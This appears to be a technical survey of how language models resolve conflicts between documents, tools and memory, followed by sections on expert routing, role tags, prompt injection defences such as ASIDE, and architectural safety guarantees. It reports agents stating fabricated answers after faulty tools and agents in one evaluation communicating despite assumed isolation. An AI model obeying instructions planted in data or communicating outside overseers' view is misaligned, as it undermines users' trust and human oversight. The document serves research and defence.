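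Jeripity Venkata then tested five recent models on 450 questions, many of them about who directed or wrote something. Each false document was a single sentence, such as "The director of X is Y". It came either alone or after the model had answered the question in the same conversation. In another test with 100 questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

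| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Telling the models to rely only on the document had the largest effect, and all five then gave the false answer essentially every time. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini therefore seem able to resist a false sentence but don't do so by default. DeepSeek's rates after answering were lower partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of those cases.

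These figures overstate how often the sentence overrode what the models knew, because the experiment included questions that the models got wrong on their own. GPT-5.5 knew 62% of the answers and DeepSeek 40%. Still, when GPT-5.5 was reminded of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence about 98% of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong. A model may also treat a bare sentence as something the user wants it to assume. The sentence always came right before the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether position in a long prompt matters.

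Smaller models given longer passages followed them less often. Yu and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ordinary RAG, these models followed the edited passage between 58% and 78% of the time.

Plausibility also affects whether models adopt a false answer. Yang and colleagues let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 questions and altered the results before the models received them. On average, the models adopted plausible false answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, 68.0% of the time. The rate fell to 36.9% for invented names and impossible numbers, and to 12.6% for unrelated answers, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor. Llama 4 Maverick likewise rejected some absurd claims, including that an Assyrian king was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

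The 14 models still adopted plausible errors 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer unaided. Most of these models were small or medium-sized, so the team also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions. These larger models adopted about half of the plausible errors, with override rates between 33% and 40%. They resisted more often than the smaller models did on average. Companies have since released newer models.

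Results conflict on how models treat facts that change over time. In the search experiment, models adopted false answers more often when the true answer changes quickly, which is sensible because their memory is more likely to be outdated. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents persuaded models less on changeable facts, and that changeability predicted this better than a fact's popularity did. By contrast, Jeripity Venkata found that for mostly stable facts, popularity mattered and the number of edits to a database entry did not. The studies used different questions and measures, so the conflict remains unresolved.

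### Whether models notice the conflict

A model that follows a false document may have missed the conflict, or it may have noticed it and followed the document anyway. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Llama 3 8B can detect contradictions. Its measure was the F1 score, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. Prompting the model gave a score of 71.2, and a separately trained detector raised it to 84.3.

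Yang and colleagues found that noticing a conflict often doesn't stop a model from adopting a false result. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from a code tool, they mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in 88% to 96% of cases and included the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across the search and code experiments, models warned the user in only 4.2% of answers with adopted errors. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

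A model's written reasoning about a conflict doesn't always determine its answer. Chen, Qian and colleagues (*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, 2026) used a prompt that makes a model write down the document's answer and its own, compare them, isolate the false claim and then decide. They inserted a sentence into this analysis saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context completely. Accuracy with false documents fell from 78.1% to 28.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but hardly changed for three Claude models. The prompt had improved the Claude models' accuracy by two to five points, so it may have helped them in some way other than through the written analysis. Gemini may also have treated the inserted sentence as an instruction, in which case the drop would overstate how much its answers depend on its analysis.

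### When models ignore correct tool results

In an audit published in April 2026, Xu and colleagues used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems by models that could write and run Python code as they worked. In one solution, a model answered 18 after its own program had returned 17. Among wrong answers, 40% to 60% contained a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the tool's result. In over half of those conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning.

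The team then counted "Tool Ignored" errors, in which the tool's result had been correct. These made up at least 15% of errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets. The only criterion for this count was that the code had returned a correct result, not that the model had considered and rejected it, so in some cases the model may have miscopied or misunderstood the result.

All these percentages are calculated only from wrong answers, which makes models look less likely to follow tools than they are. When a model corrects itself to match a correct tool result, its answer is usually right, so the case is left out of the sample. Suppose a model's reasoning conflicts with a tool result in 200 cases. The tool is right in 150 of them, and the model follows it in 120. The model's reasoning is right in the other 50, and the model keeps to it in 40. The model then follows the tool in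 130 of the 200 cases, but in only 10 of the 40 that it answers wrongly.

| | Sides with the tool | Sides with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 120 (correct answer) | 30 (wrong answer) |
| Model is right | 10 (wrong answer) | 40 (correct answer) |

This model gives the tool's answer in 130 of 200 conflicts, or 65%. But in 30 of the 40 conflicts it gets wrong, or 75%, it keeps its own answer. Counting only wrong answers can therefore make a model that usually follows its tools look as if it usually ignores them. The 15% figure also counts only wrong answers. If a model gets 40% of problems wrong and ignores a tool's result in 15% of those errors, the failure affects 6% of all problems, which is still a substantial number of avoidable mistakes.

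Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code. For each token of the program, they take the probability of the model's most likely choice, and they combine these probabilities in a geometric mean:

$$C=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 give a $C$ of 0.98, while 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80 give 0.92. If $C$ is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence in which the model expresses great confidence in the code and decides to believe the result. If $C$ is below 0.96, the sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or rethinking the solution.

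This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. SimpleTIR-7B improved by 16.6 points on one set of problems and by one to three points on the others. Its ordinary prompt explicitly allowed it to choose whether to believe the code's result, which may have encouraged it to ignore the tool. Accuracy was lower at both extremes of the threshold, where the system always told the model to trust the tool or always told it to rethink.

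Inserted sentences can have a large but poorly targeted effect on models' decisions. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, added one sentence of confidence or doubt to a model's reasoning and recorded whether it called a tool. Across nine open models and two tasks, switching from confidence to doubt increased tool use by a median of 20.6 points. Only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could solve alone, 2 points more than if the changes had been random. Calling a tool is different from believing its result, but the finding suggests that models would follow such a sentence even when the confidence estimate behind it is wrong. The accuracy of Xu and colleagues' remedy therefore depends on how well $C$ separates good code from bad.

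### When models accept faulty tool results

Other experiments find the opposite failure. Yang and colleagues gave their 14 models single-operation arithmetic problems and a code tool whose output the researchers had altered. When the output was off by 1% to 100%, sometimes with the sign also reversed, the models adopted the false number 35.5% of the time. When it was off by more than 100%, they still adopted it 24.5% of the time. The models could solve 85% of the problems without the tool, but false results overrode 33.5% of those correct answers.

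How a false result reaches the model can greatly affect whether the model adopts it. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message and 3.8% when it appeared under a context heading. For web searches, false information was about as persuasive from the user as from the tool, and slightly more persuasive under the heading. The conditions also differed in whether the model could run code itself, so the label on the output can't be the only explanation.

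Errors also accumulate across tools. When tasks required a model to look up a fact with one tool and then calculate with another, accuracy was about 98% when both tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

These results are compatible with the audit. Yang and colleagues made every tool result in this condition false, so trusting the tool always counted as an error, while Xu and colleagues looked for cases where the model answered wrongly despite a correct tool result. The tasks also differed. The audit covered competition mathematics, where a program may solve the wrong problem, so a model has more reason to doubt the program's output.

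More capable models aren't reliably less prone to over-trust. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network as a tool for classifying nodes. The agents copied its output wholesale, and those built on stronger language models did so more often, even where they could have found a better answer themselves. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), persistently misleading feedback could make agents perform worse than they did with none, and prompts that encouraged scepticism helped only modestly.

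Tools can also break instead of returning a believable falsehood. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into the files, databases and web server that four agents were using. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and gave a correct answer between 19% and 68% of the time. Between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a false answer stated as fact. In those runs, the agent had typically accepted the faulty data when it first saw it and built on it. A monitor that checked the tools' output and told the agent what to correct reduced the rate of such answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

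### When tool output replaces reasoning

A model can rely too much on a tool even when every result the tool returns is correct. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) uses competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. For example, a model asked for the minimum of an expression may use code to try many numbers and report the smallest value it finds, without showing that no smaller one exists.

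The team compared seven models with and without the tool. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the tool, and o4-mini gained 19.3 points. For problems with correct final answers, GPT-5 then judged which solution had fewer reasoning errors. It preferred the solutions written without the tool 52.4% of the time overall and 56.0% of the time when judging its own. For Claude Opus 4, it preferred the solutions written with the tool 58.6% of the time.

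The average difference is small and comes from a single judge. The difference widened as models made more tool calls, but harder problems may both require more calls and be harder to reason about. The result matters most when the user needs a justification, such as a proof. A correct answer from a numerical search may be good enough for someone who needs only the number.

### When ignoring a source is right

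The right response depends first on the task. A model summarising a contract should report a mistaken date as written, perhaps with a warning, because the user wants to know what the contract contains. If the user asks when an event happened, the model should use the most reliable evidence it has.

For questions of the second kind, the best policy depends on how often the documents are right. Pham and Tran score each correct answer as +1, each wrong answer as −1 and each refusal to answer as 0. Suppose a model's memory is right 70% of the time, so always using it earns $0.7-0.3=0.4$ per question. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is right, always following them earns

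$$\pi-(1-\pi)=2\pi-1$$

That score is 0.8 when 90% of the documents are right and zero when half are. The two policies score the same at 70%, so neither is always best. Pham and Tran prove more generally that the score of any fixed rule is linear in $\pi$, and that someone who knows $\pi$ can always do at least as well and usually better.

A good decision also needs evidence about the particular question. If $E$ is that evidence, Bayes' rule gives

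$$\log\frac{P(\text{document right}\mid E)}{P(\text{memory right}\mid E)}=\log\frac{P(\text{document right})}{P(\text{memory right})}+\log\frac{P(E\mid\text{document right})}{P(E\mid\text{memory right})}$$

where all the probabilities refer to cases of conflict. Suppose the document is right four times as often as memory in such cases. The model gives the same remembered answer in six out of six attempts, and this is 12 times as likely when its memory is right. The odds are then 4 to 12, and the model should keep its own answer. With a better collection of documents, where the initial odds are 50 to 1, the same evidence leaves odds of 50 to 12, and the model should follow the document.

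The size of a disagreement is not enough to decide it. Contrastive decoding runs a model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference. If $z_{\text{doc}}$ and $z_{\text{none}}$ are an answer's scores in the two runs, its new score is

$$z=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{doc}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{none}}$$

Suppose "Laika" scores 5 with the document and 6 without it, while "Albert II" scores 4 with it and 1 without. With $\alpha=1$, the new scores are 4 for "Laika" and 7 for "Albert II", so the model chooses the document's answer. Yu and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ for each token. On one dataset, this raised the rate at which Llama 3 8B followed edited passages from 70.2% to 88.2%. They point out that their method will also make a model follow wrong evidence faithfully.

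AdaCAD, an earlier method, increases $\alpha$ when the two runs disagree more. Pham and Tran tested it with Llama 3.1 8B and found that the disagreement was about equally large whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. When the model could answer a question alone but received a wrong document, it answered wrongly 19.9% of the time with ordinary prompting and 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD. With correct documents, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods tested.

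Their own system estimates how reliable each remembered fact is and lets the user set $\pi$. With $\pi$ set to its true value, the system beat the best of the other methods at every mixture of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. In practice an operator would have to estimate $\pi$. The advantage also disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

Prompts that encourage suspicion involve the same trade-off. The conflict-checking prompt of Chen and colleagues raised Gemini's accuracy with false documents from 63.0% to 78.1% but lowered it with true ones from 84.9% to 67.2%. If $f$ is the share of false documents, the two prompts break even when

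$$84.9-21.9f=67.2+10.9f$$

which gives $f\approx 0.54$. The suspicious prompt would therefore pay off only if more than half of the documents were false. Asking a model to check doubtful results with further tool calls is less costly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, such a prompt reduced the adoption of false search results only from 75.4% to 70.0%, but it left accuracy with correct results unchanged at 94.2%.

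A good test presents each task in two versions and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. A target such as "follow the document 95% of the time" would instead reward a model for following false documents as much as true ones. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-version test to agents, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should stop because of a problem such as a failed tool or contradictory evidence. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, handling both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

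## Measurements inside trained language models: expert modules and role tags

A conflict test shows from the outside which source a model followed. With access to the weights, researchers can also measure what happens inside the model. They have done this for expert modules and role tags, two structures found in many current language models.

### How a router chooses experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more weights without much more computation per token.

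The router is usually a single table of learned weights, $W$. Multiplying it with the token's vector $x$ gives one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into shares $g_i$. The layer keeps only the $k$ experts with the largest shares and adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$:

$$g=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx),\qquad y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}g_i\,E_i(x)$$

With four experts, scores of 3, 2, 0 and 0 become shares of 68%, 25%, 3% and 3%. If $k=2$, the output is 0.68 times the first expert's output plus 0.25 times the second's, and the other two experts do not run.

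Without correction, training tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so most designers add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use. Neither this loss nor the usual training loss refers to subjects, but many people expected the experts to divide the work by subject, with one handling medicine and another law. Several developers' reports supported this expectation by showing that different kinds of text use different experts.

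### A small group that handles every subject

In January 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues challenged this expectation in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each question they recorded the router's shares at the last token, then averaged them by domain.

An expert qualified as a candidate if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains. The team kept the candidates that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains, and they call this group a standing committee. The table shows its size and its share of the total routing weight in one middle and one deep layer of each model.

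| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 2 experts, 29.7% | 3 experts, 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 always active | 6 | 3 experts, 60.7% | 4 experts, 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 5 experts, 67.0% | 3 experts, 50.9% |

Two of OLMoE's experts get 29.7% of the router's weight, compared with the 3.1% they would get if it used all experts equally. DeepSeek's designers added two always-active experts to handle the general work and leave the others free to specialise, but a committee of heavily used experts still formed among the others.

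The rest of the experts seem to handle specialised vocabulary. In a small case study of selected words, OLMoE and Qwen3 routed words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to the same committee members in several domains, but spread chemical symbols, biomedical names and financial jargon over many experts depending on the context.

A large routing weight does not prove that an expert matters, because its output could be small or redundant. Wang and colleagues therefore blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Even on the questions it still answered, the model did worse than random guessing among four options, so blocking the committee probably disrupted the model in a general way. The team did not block equally heavily used experts outside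 the committee for comparison.

Reading only the last token is a bigger weakness. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, so similar routing at that point would be unsurprising. The load-balancing loss doesn't rule this out, since it averages over all tokens in a batch. As a check, the team repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight. However, in 6 of the 14 layers they list, the web-text committee shares no experts with the MMLU committee.

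### What the router responds to

The router's simplicity explains some of this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the scores of two tokens with vectors $x$ and $x'$ differ by $W(x-x')$. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar experts, but tokens with different vectors may also get the same experts, because $W$ can map the difference to nearly zero. A feature common to all questions in a test, such as their grammar, can thus lead to a shared committee.

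This account is also consistent with the developers' reports. Texts from different fields tend to have different vectors, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found in five models that more similar texts used more similar experts. The pattern holds for large collections of text but not for individual problems. The researchers measured which experts processed solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of their main experts, which was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems.

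Routing can also change when a model moves from processing a prompt to generating an answer. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to process an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the patterns diverged as the model generated its answer to the exam question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers hardly affected how well the model predicted the text of prompts, but it made predictions of answer text considerably worse. Measurements at the end of a prompt, like those used to identify the standing committee, may therefore be a poor guide to which experts a long answer will need.

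What an individual expert does is harder to describe than either "law" or "everything". Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal vectors into thousands of fine-grained features, and picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features of one expert fell into 11.3 groups on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random features would fall into

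$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

groups. The experts are thus more coherent than chance but far from devoted to one topic. With groups this narrow, even a true medical expert might cover several, for example anatomy and diseases, but eleven is a lot for one subject.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might mix topics within an expert. Tax law and organic chemistry rarely appear in the same text, so they seldom interfere with each other when one expert handles both. Load balancing can also mix topics. If a batch contains mostly legal text, the loss still rewards spreading its tokens over all experts, which prevents any one expert from handling all the legal text.

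Other designs may produce clearer specialists. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that rank-1 experts, which are about as small as an expert can be, develop clear meanings that hold up when researchers intervene on them. It also reports that the experts processing the same token differ by 86% across contexts. Experts this small have little room for unrelated functions, so these results may not carry over to the much larger experts in OLMoE or Qwen3.

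Nothing required these models to sort tokens by school subject, though their designers expected them to. The router could send any token to any expert, and the training loss did not reward sorting by subject. Someone who needs all knowledge of a subject in one module would have to impose that during training, for example by using labels on the data to assign modules.

### What role tags are for, and how to probe them

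A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. Role tags divide this sequence into the developer's instructions (the system role), the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its answers, and tool results. They also indicate how much authority each part has. A model should follow its user's requests unless the system instructions forbid them, and should treat a web page returned by a tool as information rather than a command.

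The tags are tokens like any others, so the model has to learn to respect them. To see whether it does, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's internal vectors. For a vector $h$, a linear probe gives role $r$ the probability

$$P(r\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h+b_r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{w_{r'}\cdot h+b_{r'}}}$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are weights learned from examples. Ordinary conversations make poor training examples, because tags and style always go together. Text under user tags consists of questions and requests, and text under reasoning tags sounds like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on them might recognise only the style.

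Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, removed this overlap. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped every passage in each of the five kinds of tag, so that only the effect of the tags could distinguish the five versions. They left out the vectors of the tags themselves and added filler text where needed so that every role started at the same position in the sequence. They accepted a probe only if it also worked on real conversations, which were not in its training data.

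### Style against tags

In March 2026, the team applied the probes for gpt-oss-20b to one conversation about growing tomatoes, with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows the average probability the probes gave to each text's original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
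| Model's answer | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's message | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The tags made almost no difference. When the model's reasoning was placed inside user tags, the probe assigned the user role a probability of only 2%. Since the probe had learned only from tags, the style of the text must shift the model's vectors in much the same direction as a tag does.

One conversation with one model is limited evidence, so the team also tested four models on 200 conversations. They compared users' messages under the correct tags with the same messages under tool tags. If the probe followed the tags, the probability of "user" in the third column of figures would be close to zero.

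| Model | "User", user tags | "Tool", user tags | "User", tool tags | "Tool", tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags raised the probability of "tool" by 6 to 15 percentage points, but style had a larger effect. The two effects can be pictured as adding together. For example, if a user's style puts "user" 3 points ahead of "tool" in the probe's score and a tool tag reduces that lead by 1, the remaining lead of 2 still gives "user" a probability of 88%.

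For the system role, position had the effect that style had for other roles. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system message that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%.

Whoever writes a text controls its style, so a system that relies on tags alone may give untrusted text the authority of a trusted source. Security researchers call this problem prompt injection.

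Role tags can still affect what a model does. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing only the role around a passage affected whether models explicitly flagged an error in it.

### Marking every data token

One response is to put the role into every token instead of only at the edges of a passage. A model begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Ordinarily the word "delete" gets the same embedding in a user's request as in an email that the model should summarise. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give it two. Instructions keep the normal embedding, while the model rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees, one pair of numbers at a time:

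$$(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\dots)\mapsto(-x_2,\,x_1,\,-x_4,\,x_3,\dots)$$

If an embedding starts with (3, 1), the rotated version used for data starts with (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no weights to train. The software around the model decides what counts as data, for example all incoming email, so the sender of an email can't switch the rotation off.

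The team applied this to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, without special safety training. For comparison, they trained the same models with special tokens around each part and a prompt that explained which part was data. The test placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and a model scored well if it carried out the instruction only in the first case.

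ASIDE raised this separation score for all six models, by 12.3 to 44.1 points. For Llama 2 7B it rose from 68.7% to 81.0%, and for Qwen3 8B from 45.3% to 71.4%. Usefulness stayed about the same for most models. The largest gain, for Mistral 7B, is less clear, because that model also carried out fewer of the instructions it should have, 25.3% instead of 45.0%. Zverev and colleagues attribute this drop to an unreliable measure, since a second test of usefulness didn't show it.

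To check that the embeddings caused the improvement, the team restored the normal embeddings of the instructions hidden in the data and changed nothing else. The model then followed those instructions almost twice as often.

A score of 71% or 81% is still far from complete separation. On one benchmark of instructions planted in data, the average rate at which models obeyed them fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell only from 45% to 36%, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE. The rotation guarantees that data looks different when it enters the network, but the weights of later layers can learn to undo the difference, and in part they did. The team compared a model with ASIDE to an ordinary one after each layer, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. For Llama 3.1 8B the similarity began near 0, rose to 0.8 by the eighth layer and ended around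 0.7.

The experiments also cover only single exchanges in which the software can separate instructions from data in advance. In an open-ended chat, a user may paste in a document containing instructions they want the model to follow.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can find a signal that the model does not use. Suppose two numbers in a model's internal vector both record whether a token is data, but later layers use only the first. A probe trained on the second number would be right every time, yet overwriting that number would not change the model's output.

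*ASIDE* contains a real case of this gap. Zverev and colleagues also tested an earlier method, ISE, which adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data, whereas ASIDE rotates them. With either method, a probe could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy right after the embedding step. But ISE didn't consistently improve the models' own separation of the two, and models with ASIDE still carried out some instructions that appeared in the data. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE, which may partly explain the different results.

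The opposite error is to conclude that a signal is missing because a probe did not find it. Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal space, but they trained their probes on neutral web text, and the probes may have missed traces of the tags that appear only in other kinds of text. Zverev and colleagues trained probes on harder examples, in which half of the data passages were themselves instructions. After several layers, these probes reliably separated instructions from data even in ordinary models. They may have relied partly on position, since the instructions came first, but the result suggests that some information about roles survives. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

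The role probes are more convincing because their readings help predict the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts whose system and user messages gave conflicting instructions. Before the model wrote anything, they used the probes to measure how strongly the input registered as system text and as user text. The ratio of the two predicted which instruction the model would follow with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length scored 0.59. The probe readings are therefore related to the model's choice, but both could depend on a third factor, such as the wording of the instructions.

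Only an intervention can show whether a model uses a role signal. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an intervention on the internal coordinates that mark a message as the model's own. When researchers wrote these coordinates into a user's message, the model claimed the message as its own, although the message had none of the usual formatting. Of the 25 models examined, 12 had no such marker, so a role signal that one model relies on may not exist in another.

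## Whether architectural constraints can serve as safety guarantees

Role signals that develop during training can differ from one model to the next, so a developer cannot base a guarantee on them. A constraint in the architecture looks more promising, because it holds regardless of the weights training produces.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that cannot reveal a patient's record in its replies to outsiders. Its engineers choose a mask that leaves no path from the record to the reply. They can conclude that the system is safe only if four premises are true:

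1. The constraint, as stated, implies the safety property.
2. The built system matches the statement.
3. No other route in the wider system carries what the constraint excludes.
4. Later training or redesign leaves the constraint in place.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If the engineers are 95% sure of each one, the chance that all four are true could be as low as $1-4\times 0.05$, or 80%.

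### Evidence on the four premises

Whether a constraint implies safety depends on what the constraint refers to. A 0 in Li and Guo's final table means the record cannot affect the reply, which is what the hospital wants. In systems with named concepts, a constraint no longer implies safety when there are reasoning shortcuts, because a proof about a "pedestrian" unit doesn't cover pedestrians whom the network classifies as something else.

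A built system can also differ from its description, as when aliasing breaks the symmetry that a convolutional network should have. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) checked for such a difference in a system that restricts the actions of AI agents. They recomputed the permitted actions from the logs of 25,452 runs and found no violations.

Information can also get around a constraint that works as described. Concept scores leaked information about the label. Zero padding revealed position until full convolution closed that channel. The hospital's mask covers only the network, so a log file or shared memory could still carry the record into another conversation. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other that July, although the evaluation's designers had assumed they were isolated. The UK's AI Security Institute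 (AISI) cites METR's investigation in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as evidence that agents sometimes behave in unintended ways.

No amount of training can undo a mask of minus infinity, but training may weaken softer constraints. In models with ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, later layers learned to undo part of the rotation. Even a hard constraint lasts only until a developer changes the design. For example, replacing written reasoning with latent tokens greatly raises a model's opaque serial depth. Developers can check for this with a program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which calculates a bound on the depth from a model's code in seconds, while doing so by hand can take several hours. For Gemma 3, the program's results were about 28% higher than the hand calculations.

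### Behaviour that the training data leave open

Watanabe (2026) argues in *The Off-Support Barrier* that training data alone cannot ensure that a model is safe. A rule such as "the agent does not leave its sandbox", the isolated environment in which it runs, concerns situations that may never occur in training. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every input the training data can contain, and therefore have the same training loss. If they behave differently on other inputs, one may be safe and the other unsafe, and the data provide no basis for choosing the safe one.

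The two-input puzzle of Ma and colleagues can illustrate this, if a wrong answer counts as dangerous. The correct product and the simpler formula differ only in the case left out of training. Showing the three training cases more often doesn't rule out the simpler formula, because both functions still fit them perfectly, but adding the fourth case does. Watanabe makes the general point that changing how often inputs appear doesn't make the unsafe solution fit any worse, so only new kinds of input can rule it out.

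This is correct, but it assumes that safety depends on inputs absent from training and that the network can represent both solutions. It also doesn't follow that behaviour on new inputs is arbitrary. Gradient descent tends toward small weights, for instance, and a strong enough mask led to the right answer in the puzzle's unseen case. Changing how often inputs appear could also affect which of several equally good solutions training reaches, so Watanabe goes too far in calling this "provably ineffective". The idea of an absent input is less clear for language models, since almost any text has some small chance of appearing in their training data. The practical problem for them is that dangerous situations may be too rare in that data to have much influence.

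Watanabe's argument is a reason to want hard constraints. A hard mask applies to every input, so it constrains both $w_+$ and $w_-$. But a mask helps only with properties that can be built into the wiring. Watanabe accepts that designers can build in properties such as symmetry, but sees no way to translate a rule about sandboxes into a condition on weights.

Developers can also check a trained network over a whole region of inputs. Suppose a network computes $a-b-0.05$, where $a$ and $b$ both equal an input between 0 and 1, and only positive outputs are unsafe. The true output is always −0.05. A method called interval bound propagation tracks only the range of each part, so it includes the impossible case where $a=1$ and $b=0$, and its upper bound on the output is 0.95. If the developer splits the input range into 25 equal pieces, $a$ and $b$ can differ by at most 0.04 within each piece.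 The upper bound is then −0.01, which proves that the network is safe over the whole range.

In Watanabe's example, the first upper bound was 0.99, and splitting the region into 31 boxes was enough to prove safety. No known method does this quickly for every network. Someone also has to choose the region and define an unsafe output, which is the difficult part for a rule like the sandbox rule.

### Storing knowledge where developers can delete it

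Instead of restricting what a model does with dangerous knowledge, developers can try to control where the model stores it. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes, with a different pattern for each kind of data. The network computes its output as usual. During backpropagation, the program multiplies the learning signal on each connection by a number $\alpha$:

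$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a value inside the network, $u$ runs over the values computed directly from $v$, and the tildes mark the modified signal. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 prevents an example from changing earlier weights through that connection.

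Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They sent the learning signal for the digits 0 to 4 only through the first 16 numbers, and for 5 to 9 only through the last 16. They also penalised large values in the code to encourage each half to specialise. A separate decoder that read only the last 16 numbers could later reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation would not have happened by itself, since a code trained on one group of digits can normally represent the other group well too.

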